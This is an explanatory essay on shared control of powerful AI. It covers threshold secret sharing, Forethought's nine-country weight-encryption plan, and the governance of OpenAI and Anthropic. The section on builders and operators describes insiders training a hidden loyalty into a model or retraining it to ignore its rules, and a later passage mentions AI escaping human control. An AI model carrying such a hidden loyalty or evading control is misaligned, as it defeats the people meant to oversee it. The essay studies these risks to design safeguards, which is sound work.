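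Under threshold control, at least *k* of *n* holders must agree before anyone can use or change a system. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this by dividing a secret key among the holders. For a threshold of two, the secret can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder receives one point on the line. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one holder learns nothing about the secret, but two points determine the line and reveal it. A threshold of five uses a curve that takes five points to determine.

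If any *k* of *n* holders can approve a decision, it takes *n* − *k* + 1 holders to block it. With nine holders and a threshold of five, it takes five to block, because if only four refuse, the other five can still go ahead. With a threshold of seven, three can block.

A higher threshold stops more sensible uses, as unanimity did in the earlier example of a committee of nine, but it also makes abuse less likely. Suppose again that each holder independently approves 80 per cent of sound proposals, and now also 20 per cent of abusive ones:

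| Holders who must agree | Holders who can block | Sound proposals that pass | Abusive proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 98% | 2% |
| 6 | 4 | 91% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 3 | 74% | 0.03% |
| 9 | 1 | 13% | Fewer than one in a million |

These figures are reassuring only if the holders decide independently. If one holder controls four others, a threshold of five gives no protection, because abusive proposals pass whenever that holder approves them, which is 20 per cent of the time. With a threshold of seven, that holder needs to persuade only two of the remaining four, so abusive proposals still pass almost 4 per cent of the time, more than a hundred times as often as when all the holders decide independently.

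The mathematics also cannot prevent willing collusion. If the threshold is seven, any seven holders can meet it, including seven who have agreed to rob or rule everyone else. A high threshold also lets as few as three holders block a decision, so they can sell their consent, or an enemy can paralyse the system by killing or capturing them.

### The people who build and run it

Forethought's nine-country plan would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how an AI behaves. Each founder would hold a part, and decryption would need six founders. Once six have agreed, whoever operates the computers running the AI may be able to copy the weights or put the AI to other uses. To keep most of their power after first unlocking the model, the founders would need equipment that required their consent for each important use.

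The contractor's engineers would have access even earlier, before anyone encrypted the weights, so a dishonest insider could keep a copy or train a hidden loyalty into the AI. Even if the nine founders then voted honestly on how to use the AI, it might serve someone else. Forethought considers insiders the greatest threat to a developer's security, especially senior executives who can demand special access. Routine research also carries some risk, since technical staff often retrain models and could produce one that ignores the original rules.

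The report proposes dividing duties, as banks do. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review all the code. Developers would also record a digital fingerprint of each finished model and store it in several places, so that anyone could later check whether the weights had changed. But a fingerprint cannot show that the model was honest when it was finished, so the keyholders would also need inspectors who understood the training process and whose jobs did not depend on the contractor.

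### OpenAI's founders and its board

OpenAI's founders argued about one-person control in 2017, while they were planning a profit-making company. Elon Musk, their main funder, wanted to run the company and initially control it. In September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk that this could leave him with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. Musk had said he did not want such control, but they thought he had shown otherwise in the negotiations. They also asked Sam Altman, another founder, why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The emails became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk left the board in 2018, and Altman became chief executive the following year.

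By 2023 a non-profit board of six governed the company. On 17 November four of its members, including Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied the company's computers, offered to hire them. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

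OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, just as the Presidium's majority in 1957 had reason to think it could dismiss Khrushchev. Both leaders found support outside the body trying to remove them. The directors had not won over employees and investors beforehand, whereas the plotters who removed Khrushchev in 1964 had first won over the Central Committee. The directors also gave so little explanation that few people had a reason to take their side.

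One can read the episode as a failure of oversight or as a useful check on a badly explained decision. Either way, the outcome depended on the company's need for its staff. If AI did most of OpenAI's research, a mass resignation would matter much less, and whoever controlled the computers might win. Employees would lose the power to rescue a popular chief executive or restrain a dangerous one.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

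Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has two controlling groups in its structure. Under its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, a company owned by its seven co-founders gets a single special share. This share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. In effect, four of the seven must agree on how to use the share, so the chief executive, Dario Amodei, cannot use it alone. The share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

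The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through a separate share. It has seats for five trustees, one of which was vacant in October. The trustees are outsiders and include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve.

This lets the trust choose four of the seven directors and leaves three to the general vote, which the founders control. But the trust can choose only three of its four freely. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says that if the trust appoints the fourth, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of employees. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee. In a close dispute between the trust and the founders, employees could therefore determine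 who holds the deciding seat.

The rules have already changed once in the founders' favour. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found no special founders' share in the charter in force in early October. At that time, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, and investors with preferred shares elected a third. The Information had reported, in *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*, that the company was asking shareholders to approve the new arrangement. The trust kept its four seats. The terms for amending or dissolving the trust are harder to judge because, as loops noted, the trust agreement was not public.

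The sale of shares in November left this division in place. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, working from the final prospectus, still counts four directors for the trust and three for the general vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, but their shares have no vote on general matters. Several shareholders have another kind of leverage because they supply Anthropic's chips or computing and have contracts that govern its financing and unpaid rent. Zinner cautions that these rights do not show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

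### How far these arrangements would hold

Chile's commanders could refuse Pinochet because each had forces that Pinochet did not command. In the nine-country project, the Netherlands comes closest to that position because a Dutch company makes machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. Japan, South Korea and Germany are also important suppliers. But withholding new equipment would not stop computers that were already running, so Forethought's plan gives all the founders access to switches that can shut down the data centres. Half of those centres would be in the United States, where a president could send soldiers to guard the buildings and engineers to disconnect the switches. Anthropic's trustees have even less power to resist, since they can elect directors but do not control any computers or engineers.

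A procedure for removing the leader has to work when the leader resists, and there is little evidence that either company's structure would. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, but he soon returned. The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust could in principle dismiss the chief executive, but nobody knows whether the staff, founders and suppliers would accept it. The nine-country plan has no stated way to expel the United States, and the other founding countries could hardly run the project without it.

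Control over its own membership is the best feature of Anthropic's trust. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote and only have to notify the board's nominating committee, so the chief executive cannot fill the trust with followers the way Stalin filled party posts. However, no outside body picks the trustees or can easily correct them if they go wrong. Anthropic's public shareholders cannot refuse to fill places on the trust, as Venice's Great Council could with the Council of Ten.

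Outsiders get the least protection. Under Forethought's plan, countries that agree not to train their own advanced AI would receive a share of the profits and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would have no vote to enforce this promise, and the members would decide which countries had kept the agreement. The plan concedes that its choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population. The coup report suggests limits that would apply even if all the holders agreed on an abuse, such as AI that refuses illegal orders, a court that can veto them, and a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens. These limits would help only if the holders could not rewrite them, but the draft treaty would let them do so with two-thirds of the votes.

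### The case for a single authority

Dividing control has drawbacks, some of which its supporters admit. Forethought acknowledges in its plan that an international project could be so slow and bureaucratic that it falls behind its competitors or makes mistakes that let AI escape human control. More participants would also give spies more people to steal from. Splitting the key reduces this danger, since a thief would need six of the nine parts, but every data centre that ran the model would still be a target.

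Speed may matter more as AI accelerates events. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. A government that needed six countries to agree might miss its chance to act. But haste can also lead to mistakes, and a single ruler has nobody to catch them. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real crisis, thought the Americans would have chosen a different and much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

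Responsibility is also clearer when one person decides. Nine holders can blame one another, or tell themselves that their own vote changed nothing, as people in the experiment with mice apparently did. Voters and courts can more easily hold a president to account for an order than work out who was responsible for a committee's secret vote. This is a strong argument for an elected leader who faces independent courts and a real risk of losing office, but it doesn't support a ruler whom nobody can remove, because knowing who is to blame is of little use when nobody can act on it.

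Joint holders could keep some of the speed of one-person control by requiring fewer people to stop an AI than to start it. An agreement could let any one of nine holders order a short emergency shutdown but require six to restart the system or put it to a new military use. Any holder could then disrupt the project for bad reasons, so the others would need a quick way to end an unjustified shutdown. A pause could also be disastrous in a war, and holders who expected a war would press beforehand for a way to bypass the shutdown mechanism.
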